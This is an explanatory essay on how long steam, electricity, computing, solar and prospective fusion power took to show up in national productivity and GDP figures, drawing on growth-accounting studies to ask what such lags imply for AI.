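# How long fusion power and other general-purpose technologies take to affect GDP, and what that implies for AI

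## What a lag is measured from and to

Steam engines, electric motors and computers each took decades to change how people worked on a scale that economists could detect in national statistics. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies. Economic historians have long studied how quickly they raise a country's output, and two newer technologies have renewed interest in the question. Fusion power would make electricity from the heat released when light atomic nuclei join, but nobody has yet built a commercial plant. Artificial intelligence (AI) already has a vast number of users, and some researchers expect it to push economic growth far above anything in the historical record. Whether the past delays are evidence against that expectation depends on what those delays consisted of. Published figures for a single technology can differ by a century because different authors measure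 the delay between different events.

How fast a technology spreads is also separate from how much it affects GDP. A gadget can reach every household in five years and barely change GDP.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

The term comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who circulated a paper on these "engines of growth" in 1992 and published it in 1995. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau 2005) restates their account as three characteristics: the technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, it keeps improving and so lowers costs for its users over time, and it helps those users invent their own products and processes.

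Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies have a little of all three, so the boundary is a matter of degree and lists differ. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), a short entry in a US government statistical report, lists the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering among its examples, alongside steam and the internet. The economic historian Alexander Field has complained that the concept admits trivial inventions such as the felt-tipped pen, which has uses everywhere, while the cotton gin had only one use but arguably a large effect on productivity.

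Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey respond in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* with a stricter list of six characteristics. A general-purpose technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, makes a further cluster of inventions possible, and helps transform economic structures, and often social and political ones. It has no close substitutes, which rules out the pen because a pencil can replace it. It also has applications across most of the economy and starts out crude. They agree with Field that other kinds of technology, such as the cotton gin, can have large effects too.

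Electricity easily qualifies as a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues imagine removing it and leaving everyone to use the next best substitute. Semaphore and a fast city post could partly replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the current in a computer or an electron microscope. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas questioned whether electricity qualifies in 2004, after examining patent citations and finding that later patents cited electrical ones less often, and across a narrower range of fields, than the theory would suggest. Bekar and colleagues reply that the inventors of television had no legal reason to cite electricity, and that the data left out computers and communications. Their reply seems right about electricity, but they also hold that failing to find the six characteristics never proves that a technology lacks them, unless its uses are few enough to list. That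 makes it so hard to show a technology isn't general-purpose that the label can't predict very much.

Fusion is a more doubtful case of a general-purpose technology, because a fusion plant would supply the same electricity to the existing grid. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, treat every new way of generating electricity as a replacement technology, because it provides the same service as the plants it displaces. Coal, gas, nuclear fission, wind and solar are all close substitutes for fusion in that sense. Bekar and colleagues class the steam turbine as a complement to the general-purpose technology of electricity rather than part of it, and a fusion reactor would have much the same role.

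Fusion might still qualify as a general-purpose technology if it made energy so cheap that people built things nobody now finds worth building, but nobody knows what its future price will be. Bekar and colleagues include the three-masted sailing ship on similar grounds, although the inventions that followed from ocean trade were technically possible without it and merely uneconomic. The ship, unlike a fusion plant, had no rival on its routes. Early versions of a technology are also a poor guide to whether it will qualify, since the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 but clearly had become one by 1990.

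In the published version of their chapter, Jovanovic and Rousseau reserve the term "general-purpose technology" for methods important enough to have a "protracted aggregate impact", meaning a long-lasting effect on the whole economy. Bekar and colleagues object to building the effect into the definition. On delays, they are surely right, because a study limited to technologies that eventually affected the whole economy leaves out those that never did. Their example is the laser. It meets the six characteristics and is used in shops, hospitals and observatories, but it fitted into the existing economy and caused no visible upheaval in the national figures.

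### Where the clock starts and where it stops

A lag can start when scientists establish a principle, when someone builds a prototype (the first working version at laboratory scale), when engineers build a pilot or demonstration plant to show that the technology works at or near useful scale, or at the first commercial sale. Gross and colleagues generally begin with the prototype, but they date nuclear power from 1941, when a British government committee had only proposed uranium as a source of power. For power stations, they date the market from the first commercial units that supply the grid, leaving out demonstration plants.

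General-purpose technologies are harder to date, because each is a growing body of knowledge with no single founding device. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar stressed the practical dynamo of 1867 in an earlier book, but now think they overemphasized it. Thomas Edison's light bulb dates from 1879 and his Pearl Street power station in New York from 1882. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the electrical era by use, starting it in 1894, when electricity supplied about 1% of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. They find that US productivity growth picked up only after 1915. The delay to 1915 is 48 years from the dynamo, 33 from Pearl Street, or 21 from the 1% mark. By the same rule, the computer era starts in 1971, nearly two decades after a mainframe predicted the winner of a US presidential election. Measuring AI's lag requires the same choice of starting point.

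The end points vary at least as much. The International Energy Agency counts from the first prototype to 1% of the market in whichever country moves first. For a handful of young energy technologies, that takes between 18 and more than 100 years, according to Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020). Other researchers have used 1% of the world's energy supply, 10% of a technology's eventual saturation level, or the climb from 5% to 25% of world energy. Gross and colleagues, who collected these definitions, found no agreement among them. They chose the year in which the number of units in use, or the installed capacity, first reaches 20% of its recorded peak.

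That last measure is a fifth of the technology's own peak, not of the market. A power source that peaks at 5% of a country's electricity would therefore reach "widespread" use at roughly 1% of supply. The date can also change later if the technology has not yet peaked. *Innovation in energy*, an earlier presentation by Gross, used 20% of a country's electricity production as the endpoint for generating technologies, and the median time from invention was 50 years. The published median, which used 20% of peak capacity, was 43 years.

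All of these measure adoption. Two later end points concern output. One is a visible rise in the productivity of an industry that uses the technology, and the other is a visible rise in national productivity. The two can be far apart in time. For example, if an industry produces 5% of national output and its productivity growth rises by two percentage points, the direct effect on national productivity growth is a tenth of a point, which is easy to miss. A technology can also be widely used without either rise being visible. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

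### One technology, many lags

Solar cells have well-documented dates at every stage. In 1839 the French physicist Edmond Becquerel noticed that metal electrodes in a solution produced small currents when light fell on them. William Grylls Adams and Richard Evans Day found in 1876 that light also produced a current in solid selenium, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy. In 1883 the American inventor Charles Fritts made working selenium cells, which he hoped would compete with Edison's coal-fired stations. His cells turned less than 1% of the sunlight into electricity. *April 25, 1954* (2009), a short history from the American Physical Society, gives an efficiency of about 6% for the silicon cell that Bell Labs demonstrated on that day.

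Commercial licences followed in 1955, and a one-megawatt solar plant opened in California in 1982. Gross and colleagues date the market for grid-connected solar from 1991, when Germany began subsidising panels on private roofs.

For the other end of the lag, Gross and colleagues report that German solar capacity passed a fifth of its 2015 peak in 2009. Worldwide, solar supplied 1.1% of electricity in 2015, according to the research group Ember. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* puts solar generation in 2025 at 2,778 terawatt-hours, nearly 9% of the 31,779 terawatt-hours of world demand that Argus Media reports from the same review.

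| Clock starts | Years to 20% of Germany's 2015 peak capacity (2009) | Years to about 1% of world electricity (2015) | Years to nearly 9% of world electricity (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becquerel's observation, 1839 | 170 | 176 | 186 |
| Selenium experiments, 1876 | 133 | 139 | 149 |
| Fritts's selenium cells, 1883 | 126 | 132 | 142 |
| Bell Labs' silicon cell, 1954 | 55 | 61 | 71 |
| First commercial licences, 1955 | 54 | 60 | 70 |
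| First one-megawatt plant, 1982 | 27 | 33 | 43 |
| German rooftop programme, 1991 | 18 | 24 | 34 |

The answers run from 18 years to 186, and most of the difference comes from the start date. Moving the start from the selenium experiments to the silicon cell shortens any lag by 78 years. Starting from "the prototype" does not help much, because both Fritts's selenium cells and Bell Labs' silicon cell could be called that. Gross and colleagues choose 1954 because engineers could quickly put the silicon cell to practical use. That choice is sensible for a historian, but it relies on hindsight. Fritts could not have known that selenium was the wrong material, and someone with a new prototype today cannot be sure whether it is more like his invention or Bell Labs'.

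The lag also depends on which country is measured. Greentech Media's *Global solar PV market sees record growth in 2015* reports that solar supplied 8% of electricity demand in Germany and Italy when it supplied a little over 1% worldwide. The German date of 2009 is provisional because the threshold depends on the eventual peak in capacity. Germany had 10.6 gigawatts that year, above the threshold of 7.9, but if the eventual peak were twice the 2015 capacity, the threshold would be nearly 16 gigawatts and the date would be later.

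A column for national productivity would be much harder to fill in. A unit of electricity does the same work whether it comes from a solar panel or a coal plant, so any gain to the wider economy from solar has to come mainly through lower prices, as it would with fusion.

### Output, productivity and growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. To compare years, statisticians remove the effect of price changes. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that remains after economists subtract the contributions of additional labour and capital, which is called growth accounting. Reed College's *Case of the Day*, a teaching text, cites the economist Edward Denison's breakdown of US national income growth, which averaged 3.89% a year from 1948 to 1973. Denison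 attributed 1.46 percentage points to labour (including better education) and 0.77 to capital, which left 1.66 for TFP.

TFP is a remainder, so besides technology it picks up economies of scale, the movement of underemployed farm workers into city jobs, new regulations and even the weather. Some new technology is also built into new machines, which makes it hard to separate from capital. Estimates therefore differ. For the same years in which Denison found 1.66, Dale Jorgenson found 0.92, and Angus Maddison put the US figure at 0.77 for 1950 to 1973. All three found a sharp fall after 1973, but it is still better to use one economist's series when looking for a few tenths of a point from a new technology.

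Raising the level of output is different from permanently raising its growth rate. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year and a new technology eventually makes output 10% higher than it would otherwise have been. If the gain arrives over ten years, growth is about 3% for that decade and then returns to 2%. If it arrives over forty years, growth is about 2.2% during that period, and few people would notice. In both cases output ends up 10% higher and stays there. A technology that permanently raised growth from 2% to 3% would leave output about 63% higher after fifty years, and the gap would keep widening.

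Bekar and colleagues argue that without new technology, each additional machine or building would add less than the one before, and growth would fade. A general-purpose technology may do no more than prevent that. GDP would then be higher than it would have been, but without a jump in the growth rate that could be dated, so the lack of a jump doesn't prove that the technology had no effect. In simulations of a model that Carlaw and Lipsey published in 2011, the arrival of such a technology had no consistent link with faster or slower growth, and the effects of several technologies at different stages usually cancelled out. A model is weak evidence about history, and they built this one to reflect their own view of how technologies develop, but the argument about a missing jump doesn't depend on it.

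GDP can also rise before a new power station produces any electricity, because GDP counts investment, including construction. If a country with a GDP of $1,000 billion starts spending $20 billion a year on new plants, half of it on imported equipment, the boom adds at most $10 billion, or 1% of GDP, because imports do not count as domestic production. It adds less if the builders and steel would otherwise have gone to other projects. The spending raises growth only in the first year, because a second year at the same rate does not increase GDP further. When construction stops, its contribution to GDP disappears.

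All of this can happen before the plants sell any electricity. Output per hour need not change during construction, because the extra output takes extra hours of work. Once the plants are running, each worker has more equipment, so labour productivity can rise. TFP rises only if output grows by more than the extra labour and capital can explain. Dating the end of a lag by GDP alone could therefore put it years too early.

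## Steam, electricity and computers in national growth accounts

Economists can estimate how much of a country's growth came from a single technology, even if growth as a whole never jumped. They split an ordinary growth account more finely, with one entry for the capital that embodies the technology and another for TFP growth in the sector that produces it. The technology's contribution is then:

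*(income share of the technology's capital × growth of that capital) + (output share of the producing sector × TFP growth in that sector)*

The income share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of that capital. Economists use it as the weight because, in a competitive market, a machine's owner earns roughly what the machine adds to output. To explain labour productivity instead of total output, they use the growth of capital per worker.

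Railways added 0.26 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker between 1850 and 1870, based on estimates in Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004). Railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year and railway profits were 2.1% of GDP. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.12 points from capital. The railways' TFP grew by 3.5% a year and their output was 4.0% of GDP, so TFP growth contributed another 0.14 points.

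A technology's contribution to growth depends as much on its share of GDP as on how fast its capital grows. Between 1830 and 1850 railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year, nearly four times as fast as in the decades that followed. But railway profits were only 0.6% of GDP, so the new capital added 0.14 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, hardly more than it did later. A new technology can double every few years and still add little to growth because it starts so small.

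### Steam's late and modest peak

Crafts applied the formula to stationary engines in mines and factories, to railways and to steamships. The figures are the percentage points a year that steam added to British labour productivity growth.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
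| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Steam added almost nothing to national productivity growth over the next sixty years, which cover most of the Industrial Revolution. Its contribution peaked about a century after the patent, and was still modest compared with GDP growth, which averaged 2.4% a year between 1831 and 1873.

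In 1830 Britain had few steam engines. They provided 165,000 horsepower, no more than water did, and made up about 1.5% of the capital stock. Water power was still cheaper for many users. As late as 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

Watt's engines also ran on low-pressure steam, which wasted coal. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, pioneered high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century, but textile mills had no economic reason to install them until the Lancashire boiler arrived in the early 1840s. After 1850, once physicists could explain why high pressure saved fuel, manufacturers raised the pressure much further. Coal consumption per horsepower-hour fell from 12.5 pounds in a Watt engine to 5 in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth. In a Lancashire mill, one horsepower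 of steam cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Shipowners gained even more, because coal took up room that cargo could have filled. In 1870 steamships were profitable only on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles, but by the 1890s they could profitably sail from Britain to the Far East.

Crafts inferred the TFP growth of stationary engines from these costs, because a fall in the real cost of a service means suppliers need fewer resources to provide it. After adjusting for inflation, one horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. A saving of £3.90 on each of 9.66 million horsepower comes to about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is 0.05 percentage points a year.

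The underlying data are sparse, especially between 1800, when Watt's patent expired, and the first factory returns in 1838. But even if steam contributed three times as much before 1830 as Crafts estimates, its contribution was still small, at well under 0.1 percentage points.

Crafts's figures give little support to the view, held by some theorists of general-purpose technologies, that a late-Victorian slowdown occurred because the gains from steam ran out before electricity arrived. Steam's total contribution fell by only a tenth of a percentage point after 1870, and investment in stationary engines added more to industrial productivity growth in 1870–1910 (0.39 points a year) than in 1830–70 (0.18 points).

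### Electricity in the United States

The most useful growth accounts for electricity are for the United States. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) estimates that electricity contributed 0.56 percentage points a year to US growth from 1899 to 1929, and 0.98 points a year from 1919 to 1929. These averages imply a contribution of about 0.35 points a year before 1919. That figure is probably too high, because Crafts had to apply electricity's 1925 share of the capital stock to the whole period.

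Most of the 0.98 is an allowance that Crafts added to the basic formula for spillovers, which are productivity gains to a technology's users beyond the return on the equipment they bought. Manufacturing TFP growth rose from 0.5% a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3% in 1919–29, as firms gave each machine its own electric motor and redesigned their factories. Paul David and Gavin Wright compared industries and concluded that the new motors accounted for 2.4 points of that growth. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, and Crafts assumed no effect elsewhere, so the national spillover was about 0.7 points. Without the spillover, electricity would have contributed about 0.3 points in the 1920s, less than steam at its peak and no more than electricity had contributed before 1919.

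The evidence that electric motors caused the productivity surge of the 1920s therefore depends on a correlation across industries. Edquist and Henrekson (2006) report in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* that, in an earlier test by David on 15 industries, the spread of motors explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much productivity growth changed. They consider his later work with Wright more convincing. They also find that TFP grew by 3.5% a year in the electrical machinery industry in 1919–29, compared with 5.1% in US manufacturing as a whole. The gains seem to have gone mainly to the industries that used the machinery, which is consistent with a large spillover.

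Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, give electricity less credit. They rebuilt the US accounts for 1899–1941 with 38 sectors and a better measure of workers' schooling. They estimated TFP growth at 1.3% a year, below John Kendrick's 1961 estimate of 1.7%, because Kendrick's residual included much of the effect of rising education. They then tested the economist Robert Gordon's argument that a few "great inventions" drove growth in this era. Gordon's list is electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and communications and entertainment, along with what grew out of them.

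The great inventions contributed 0.27 percentage points a year to TFP growth in 1899–1909 and 0.84 in 1929–41. They accounted for about 38% of TFP growth over the whole period, but only 21% if wholesale and retail trade is excluded. All of trade was included on the grounds that motor vehicles made supermarkets possible. Trade, railways and farming, which were large, long-established sectors, contributed most over the four decades. Bakker and colleagues reject the idea that spillovers from inventions such as electricity drove US productivity growth, although they calculate that spillovers could have lifted the great inventions' share to 55% in the 1930s. Since Crafts is a co-author, his earlier estimate of 0.7 points for electricity in the 1920s is best read as the upper end of a range.

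The 2019 version of the paper concludes that the great inventions were less dominant in TFP growth than their predecessors had been in the British Industrial Revolution. This is compatible with steam's small contribution, because the British comparison covers a group of industries. In *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2002) found that cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways accounted for 0.34 of the 0.56 percentage points of British TFP growth between 1780 and 1860. Much of that progress, especially in the early decades, owed nothing to steam.

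### Computers and Solow's remark

Robert Solow's line about the computer age appeared in the New York Times Book Review on 12 July 1987, according to Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote a definitive citation*. It caught on because productivity growth had slumped as firms filled their offices with computers. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that US labour productivity grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997.

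*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1999) reviews the many explanations economists had offered for why computers had not visibly raised productivity. The first is that computers made up a small share of GDP and of the capital stock, so they were not "everywhere" in the sense that matters to national accounts. Growth accounting calculates an input's contribution by multiplying its growth rate by its share of income. From 1974 to 1990 the US stock of computer hardware grew by 28.8% a year, but hardware earned only 1.0% of national income, so it added 0.29 percentage points a year to output growth.

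Crafts modelled his growth accounts on those of Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the US Federal Reserve. Their accounts cover computer hardware, software and communications equipment. Their revised estimates, which Crafts reproduces, imply the following split of labour productivity growth outside farming.

| Period | Labour productivity growth (% a year) | From computing and communications (points) | From everything else (points) |
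|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–90 | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1991–95 | 1.54 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43 | 1.79 | 0.64 |

On these figures, computing was already providing half of US productivity growth when Solow made his remark, and growth was low because other sources contributed so little. Crafts argues that the paradox stemmed largely from unrealistic expectations of how much computing would contribute so soon. Before 1995, computing was adding more to growth each year than steam ever had, and about as much as electricity had over its first three decades in the accounts.

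He is right about the expectations, but the accounts don't show whether computers were worth what firms spent on them. Of the 0.68 points for 1974–90, 0.41 comes from firms' purchases of equipment, and that figure is calculated by assuming that the equipment earned a normal return. If half the computers had sat idle, the measured contribution of computer capital would be the same, and the waste would appear as lower TFP growth elsewhere. The remaining 0.27 points come from rapid progress in making the equipment and don't depend on that assumption. The estimates also vary with the definitions used. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, who used a broader measure of income, put the contribution of this capital at 0.32 points for 1973–90, compared with 0.52 in Crafts's 2001 paper for almost the same years.

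After 1995, computers did raise measured productivity growth. Productivity growth rose by 0.89 percentage points between the last two periods in the table, and computing's contribution rose by 0.92 points, enough to account for the whole acceleration. Oliner and Sichel's first published estimates, which ran to 1999, had attributed about two thirds of the acceleration to computing.

Edquist and Henrekson studied six countries, and national labour productivity clearly accelerated in the late 1990s only in the United States. France, Germany, the UK, Sweden and Finland used the same technology, and the industries that made it had very fast productivity growth there too. Bart van Ark and colleagues estimated that retailing, wholesaling and finance accounted for 0.90 points of the 1.1-point gap in productivity growth between America and Europe. Access to the technology was evidently not enough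 to produce a national acceleration within a few years.

The American acceleration lasted about a decade, and from around 2005 productivity growth fell back to roughly its pace before 1995. Bakker and colleagues cite an estimate that producers of computing and communications equipment added 0.43 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the whole of 1974–2012, compared with 0.77 in 1996–2001. The 0.43 points still made up 54% of US TFP growth outside farming, because the rest of the economy added so little.

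Jovanovic and Rousseau, writing in 2005 just as the surge was ending, found that productivity grew more slowly in both the electricity and computer eras than in the decades immediately before each. They reasoned that if computing followed electricity's path, which included a recovery after 1915, growth would pick up over the following decades. In earlier work they had argued that growth in the first half of the twenty-first century would outpace that of the 1950s and 1960s. Growth in the century's first two decades fell far short of that forecast.

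Two eras are very few to draw a pattern from, and they didn't match closely even at the time. The slowdown around computers was deeper and began more than a decade before 1971, when Jovanovic and Rousseau start the computer era. They acknowledge that economists disagreed over whether computers had anything to do with the slowdown.

### What growth accounts leave out

A growth account records what a technology's capital contributed. It doesn't show how much poorer the country would have been without the technology, because investors would have put their money into something else. Robert Fogel argued in 1964 that without railways, the United States would have dug more canals and dredged more rivers, and the capital would have earned a similar return. He estimated that railways had raised US output in 1890 by about 4%. Nick von Tunzelmann's similar calculation for Britain implied that without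 Watt's engine, national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower.

Fogel's rule counts only the TFP part of each contribution. Steam's contribution in 1850–70 falls from 0.41 points to 0.21, and computing's in 1974–90 falls from 0.68 to 0.27. Electricity's contribution to labour productivity in 1899–1929, which Crafts put at 0.54 in his 2002 paper, falls to 0.30, most of which is the disputed spillover. Computing still ranks above steam, but the gaps between the technologies become small. Crafts suspects that most economists would want an answer somewhere between the two methods. Fogel's rule assumes that all the money invested in railways could have gone into canals without lowering returns, while the full account, read as the net effect of the technology, assumes that the money would otherwise not have been invested at all.

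Spillovers to users could push the estimates the other way. As a deliberately generous test, Crafts credited steam with all the TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860. That adds 0.22 percentage points a year to steam's contribution, which would still leave it below computing's contribution before 1995. The test almost certainly credits steam with far too much, since inventors designed the famous textile machines of the eighteenth century for other sources of power. Crafts included no spillovers for computing because nobody had managed to measure them. Stiroh's study of US industries from 1974 to 1991 found no clear effect of computer investment on TFP growth. But TFP growth outside computer production rose sharply in the late 1990s, and Crafts thought spillovers were probably part of the reason. National accounts also mostly miss spending on reorganisation and training,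 which distorts the timing of the estimated effects.

Price measurement is another weak point. US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine twice as powerful at the same price counts as much cheaper, which raises measured real investment in computers. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that relative computer prices fell by a factor of about 10,000 after 1960, while the relative price of electricity fell by a factor of about 10 over the twentieth century. Part of that gap arises because computer prices are better measured, since the electricity series tracks the price of a kilowatt-hour and ignores improvements in motors and appliances. Crafts estimates that the quality adjustment added a little under 0.2 points to computing's annual contribution before 1995. Without it, computing's contribution would still have been far larger than steam's, but about the same as electricity's.

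Adjusting prices for quality also changes productivity estimates for early electrical industries. Edquist and Henrekson report that Swedish motor prices fell by about 70% between 1919 and 1929, while consumer prices fell by 37%. With quality-adjusted prices, labour productivity in Sweden's electrical machinery industry grew by about 12% a year in the 1920s. American electrical manufacturers might also look less weak after comparable adjustments.

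Price adjustments can't fully capture the benefit of goods that didn't exist before. Statisticians can compare a new computer with last year's model, but the first telephone had no earlier model to compare it with. William Nordhaus, whom Edquist and Henrekson cite, has argued that government statisticians have no practical way to measure how much new technologies improve everyday life. All three technologies probably did more for people than these accounts record, but nobody knows how much more each one did.

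### Dating the contributions

Edquist and Henrekson measure the delay from an invention to a substantial rise in productivity growth. They get about 140 years from Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, 85 to 90 from Watt's, and 40 to 50 for both electricity and computing. Crafts concluded in 2002 that each new technology had taken less time than the last to produce a significant benefit.

That trend toward shorter lags depends heavily on which steam engine is taken as the start. Edquist and Henrekson point out that the high-pressure engine took only 20 to 40 years to visibly affect productivity, no longer than electricity or computing. High pressure was an improvement to an existing machine, so starting there makes steam's lag look shorter. But the dynamo and the transistor also came late in long lines of research. Three technologies with start dates this flexible can't establish that lags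 are shrinking.

The 40-year lag also measures the wait for productivity growth to accelerate, which happens after a technology first contributes to growth. If a tenth of a percentage point a year counts as a visible contribution, electricity had reached that level in the earliest period Crafts's accounts cover, within a few decades of the first power stations. Computing had reached it by 1974–90, and economists were still looking for its contribution well after that. The table shows the first contribution and the acceleration separately. Peak sizes are in percentage points a year, and the electricity figure is for growth in total output, not labour productivity.

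| Technology | Invention | First commercial use | First contribution above 0.1 points | Visible acceleration in productivity | Peak contribution | Size at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1712 (Newcomen), 1765 (Watt) | Mines, from 1712 | 1830–50 | After 1850 | 1850–70 | 0.41 |
| Electricity, US | 1867 (practical dynamo) | 1882 (Pearl Street) | By 1899–1919 | 1920s | 1919–29 | 0.98 with spillovers, about 0.3 without |
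| Computing and communications, US | 1947 (transistor) | Early 1950s (mainframes) | By 1974–90 | After 1995 | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

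## Evidence from factories and firms on why the gains came late

National figures show that American factory productivity surged in the 1920s, forty years after the first power stations, but not why it took so long. The best-known explanation is David's (1990) argument in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electric motors did little for a factory's productivity until its owner had rebuilt the factory around them.

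David was responding to Solow's remark about computers. In 1990 the microprocessor was about twenty years old, roughly as old as Edison's lamp and the first power stations were in 1900. A sceptic in 1900 could have complained about dynamos as Solow did about computers, and the productivity statistics of the time would have supported the complaint.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

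In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. The building had to be strong enough to support the shafts, and owners built it with several stories to keep them short. The belts all ran at the same speed, according to History News Network's account of David's paper. Machines had to stand within reach of the shafts, even if that put them in a poor order for the work, and a repair could stop the whole factory.

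Electric motors changed little of this at first. In group drive, a motor turned a shaft that powered a group of machines through belts. Manufacturers usually added the motors to existing factories, so the layout and flow of work stayed much the same. Capital costs rose because the old engines and belts often stayed in place, unused. Factories had more equipment but not much more output, which hurt measured productivity.

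The large savings came with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor and electric wires replaced the shafts and belts. New factories no longer needed heavy frames, so they cost less to build, and they could spread out over a single storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order materials moved through the plant, and rearrange them later. Mechanics could shut down one section while the rest kept running. Devine (1983) described this shift in *From Shafts to Wires* and judged that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output manufacturers got from their capital and labour.

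In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and electric light had reached only 3% of American homes. Both took about two decades to pass 50%. David thought engineers understood electricity's potential by 1900 but manufacturers had good reasons to wait. Scrapping a steam or water plant that still worked made no sense, so the best electric factories appeared first in fast-growing industries such as tobacco and transport equipment, which needed new buildings anyway. Architects and engineers had to learn the new designs site by site. Their firms were small and lost staff to one another, so none could keep the benefit of what it had learned. Cheaper electricity after 1914–17 made the change worthwhile for many owners.

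David's statistical evidence was a correlation across industries between the use of electric motors and the productivity surge of the 1920s. He attributed about half of the surge to the motors. The correlation was loose enough that other causes could have contributed substantially, and motor capacity doesn't show whether factories had been redesigned. David's argument about redesign depends on historical accounts.

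### Cheap power or a new factory?

Later researchers have found data on units smaller than whole industries. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that didn't, so there were gains within individual plants. This doesn't explain why other owners waited.

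Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) argue in *Powering Up Productivity* that many manufacturers couldn't get cheap electricity. Their census data cover 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940, which made up a third to a half of US manufacturing in the earlier decades. Early power lines couldn't carry electricity far at reasonable cost, and hydroelectric plants produced it much more cheaply than most alternatives. The benefit of being near one ran out at about 70 kilometres. Even in 1947, manufacturers beyond that distance paid about one cent more per kilowatt-hour, a difference equal to around half the average price.

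They compared industries that had used a lot of power in 1890, such as flour milling and steel, with industries that had used little. If electricity raised productivity, the heavy power users should have pulled further ahead in counties near a hydroelectric plant than in counties without one. Comparing the gap between industries removes the effect of general advantages of riverside cities, such as good transport.

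By 1900, being near a hydroelectric plant had raised labour productivity by 4% in an industry at the 75th percentile of power use relative to one at the 25th, a difference that did not exist in 1880. It grew to about 11% by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, as most earlier studies had done, they found no clear gain until 1930. They argue that the national gains came late because most factories had no access to cheap power, while factories that had it benefited quickly.

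Factories near the plants also reorganised quickly. Within about ten years they had more capital per worker, more low-skilled production workers and fewer craftsmen. A textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, ran on electric motors from 1894 because the river bank was too steep for its owners to use the water directly. The motors were at least six times as powerful as anything General Electric had built before, so the mill needed new inventions as well as a new power source, but it did not have to wait long for them.

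Their evidence that price mattered is strong, but it is weaker as evidence against David. The early gain of 4% is the least secure result, because they measured access with a map of the plants that existed in 1912. When they used only plants already running in 1900, the estimates became much noisier, though they still found gains by 1920. The average industry also had only 0.07 horsepower of electricity per worker in 1900, compared with 0.5 in 1910.

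The timing is also a problem, because the advantage of being near a hydroelectric plant stopped growing in 1920, just as national manufacturing productivity began to grow quickly. The comparison can detect only gains that were larger in industries that used a lot of power, and the savings David described from better factory layout needn't have been larger there. A factory that assembled light goods might have used little power and still gained a great deal from moving its machines. Cheap power may therefore explain much of who electrified early without explaining the productivity growth of the 1920s.

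### Learning how to build a mill

Cotton spinning in France is a better test of reorganisation, because factory production there started from nothing. Before mechanisation, women spun yarn at home, one thread at a time. British inventors developed spinning machines in the 1760s and 1770s, and the first version of the spinning jenny alone roughly tripled output per worker. By 1806 French entrepreneurs knew about the machines and could buy them from French makers, but hardly anybody knew how to lay out a cotton mill, distribute power through it, or stop the machines from shaking the walls apart.

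*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) uses government surveys of individual plants to trace what happened next. It compares cotton with metallurgy and paper milling, where owners had run plants for centuries and could fit new equipment into them. The later figures for all three industries come from a census that began in 1839.

| Industry | Plants in first survey | Plants in later census | Growth in output per worker | Share of early plants that survived |
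|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning | 340 (1806) | 528 | 82% | 5% |
| Metallurgy | 470 (1811) | 896 | 68% | 38% |
| Paper milling | 520 (1794) | 347 | 33% | 12% |

The cotton figure excludes the gain from replacing hand spinning with machines, since every mill in the first survey already had them. Most of the improvement came from the disappearance of unproductive mills. In 1806 a mill at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th percentile, and by 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2. Productivity grew by 3.9% a year at the 10th percentile but only 1.0% at the 90th. In metallurgy and paper, good and bad plants improved together.

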